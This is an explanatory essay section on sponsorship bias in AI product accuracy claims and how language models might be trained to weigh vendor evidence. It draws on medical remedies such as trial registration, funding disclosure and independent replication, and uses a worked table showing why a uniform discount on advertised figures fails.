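In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach at an earlier stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained models on AI-written documents about the rules the models were meant to follow. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which rules the documents discussed.

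For product claims, the equivalent would be to train a model to explain why a company's own test can mislead even when its numbers are all correct. The model could practise by advising a hospital manager on a brochure or a head teacher on a sales pitch. Nobody appears to have tried this. Unlike choosing to behave well, weighing evidence requires facts about who ran a test and how, which the model may not have learned.

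Raters' preference for confident answers and dislike of refusals would work against this training. If raters also dislike "I don't know of an independent test," preference optimization could undo the training. A developer could avoid this by showing raters the independent test result before they choose between answers, but each comparison would cost more, and the method would work only for products that have been independently tested.

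### Medicine's remedies

Medicine has relied on three main remedies for sponsorship bias, and each has an equivalent for AI products.

**Registration** means listing a trial and its main outcome in a public database before the trial starts. Leading medical journals have required this since 2005. It lets outsiders notice when a trial's results never appear or its main outcome changes. A company that registered tests of its AI detector on five kinds of text could no longer quietly advertise only the best result. The other four results would also become text that a model could learn from. Registration costs little, but it works only if companies must register and somebody checks the results against the plan.

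**Disclosure** means that authors state who paid for a study. It takes the fewest resources of any remedy and resembles labelling a training page with its source. It doesn't change the results, so readers must still allow for the sponsor's interest.

In **independent replication**, someone with no stake in the product repeats the test, as the University of Michigan team did with Epic's sepsis alarm. This is the most expensive of the three remedies, but the only one that produces a new figure for a model to learn.

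### When distrust goes too far

An experiment with doctors shows how disclosure can go wrong. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent American internists short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied each trial's rigor and whether the summary named a drug company or the US National Institutes of Health as the funder, or didn't mention funding. The 269 doctors who replied could tell the rigorous trials from the weak ones.

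Doctors were also less willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial, with odds about half those for a government-funded trial. They rated company-funded trials as less rigorous than trials with the same methods whose summaries mentioned no funding. The effect of company funding was about as large for the most rigorous trials as for the others.

Doctors can reasonably discount sponsored trials somewhat, since these favour the sponsor's product more often than independent trials do. But a doctor who discounts a large, careful trial as heavily as a poor one may withhold a drug that works. Companies pay for many trials of new drugs, so there may be no independent trial to use instead.

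A language model that distrusted every vendor would make the same mistake. Suppose a developer found that companies overstate their detectors' accuracy by 13 points on average and trained a model to subtract 13 points from every advertised figure. The table applies this rule to the four invented detectors from the scoring example.

| Detector | Advertised | Measured | Error if the model repeats the advertised figure | Error if it subtracts 13 points |
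|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 53% | +45 | +32 |
| B | 95% | 80% | +15 | +2 |
| C | 90% | 89% | +1 | −12 |
| D | 80% | 88% | −8 | −21 |
| Average | 90.75% | 77.5% | +13 | 0 |

The rule brings the average signed error to zero but hardly makes the individual answers more accurate. Their average absolute error is about 17 points with or without the rule, which has moved much of the error from the companies that exaggerated to the ones that told the truth. A developer who looked only at the signed error would wrongly think the problem was solved. A teacher who followed the model's advice would still choose detector A, the worst of the four.

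Uniform distrust could also reduce the supply of good evidence. A company that pays for a large, registered trial hopes that buyers will believe the result. If chatbots treat that trial like any other advertisement, the company has less reason to run one. A good answer about GitHub's coding assistant, for example, would report the result of the company's randomised trial, the kind of task it tested, and the fact that GitHub ran it.

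A better discount would therefore depend on both who the company is and how it tested its product. A registered test on realistic material deserves more weight than a bare percentage on a product page. To check that a remedy hasn't gone too far, developers should report the model's errors separately for products that perform as well as advertised or better. If the model starts to strongly underestimate these products after training, it has learned to distrust sellers in general instead of judging their evidence.
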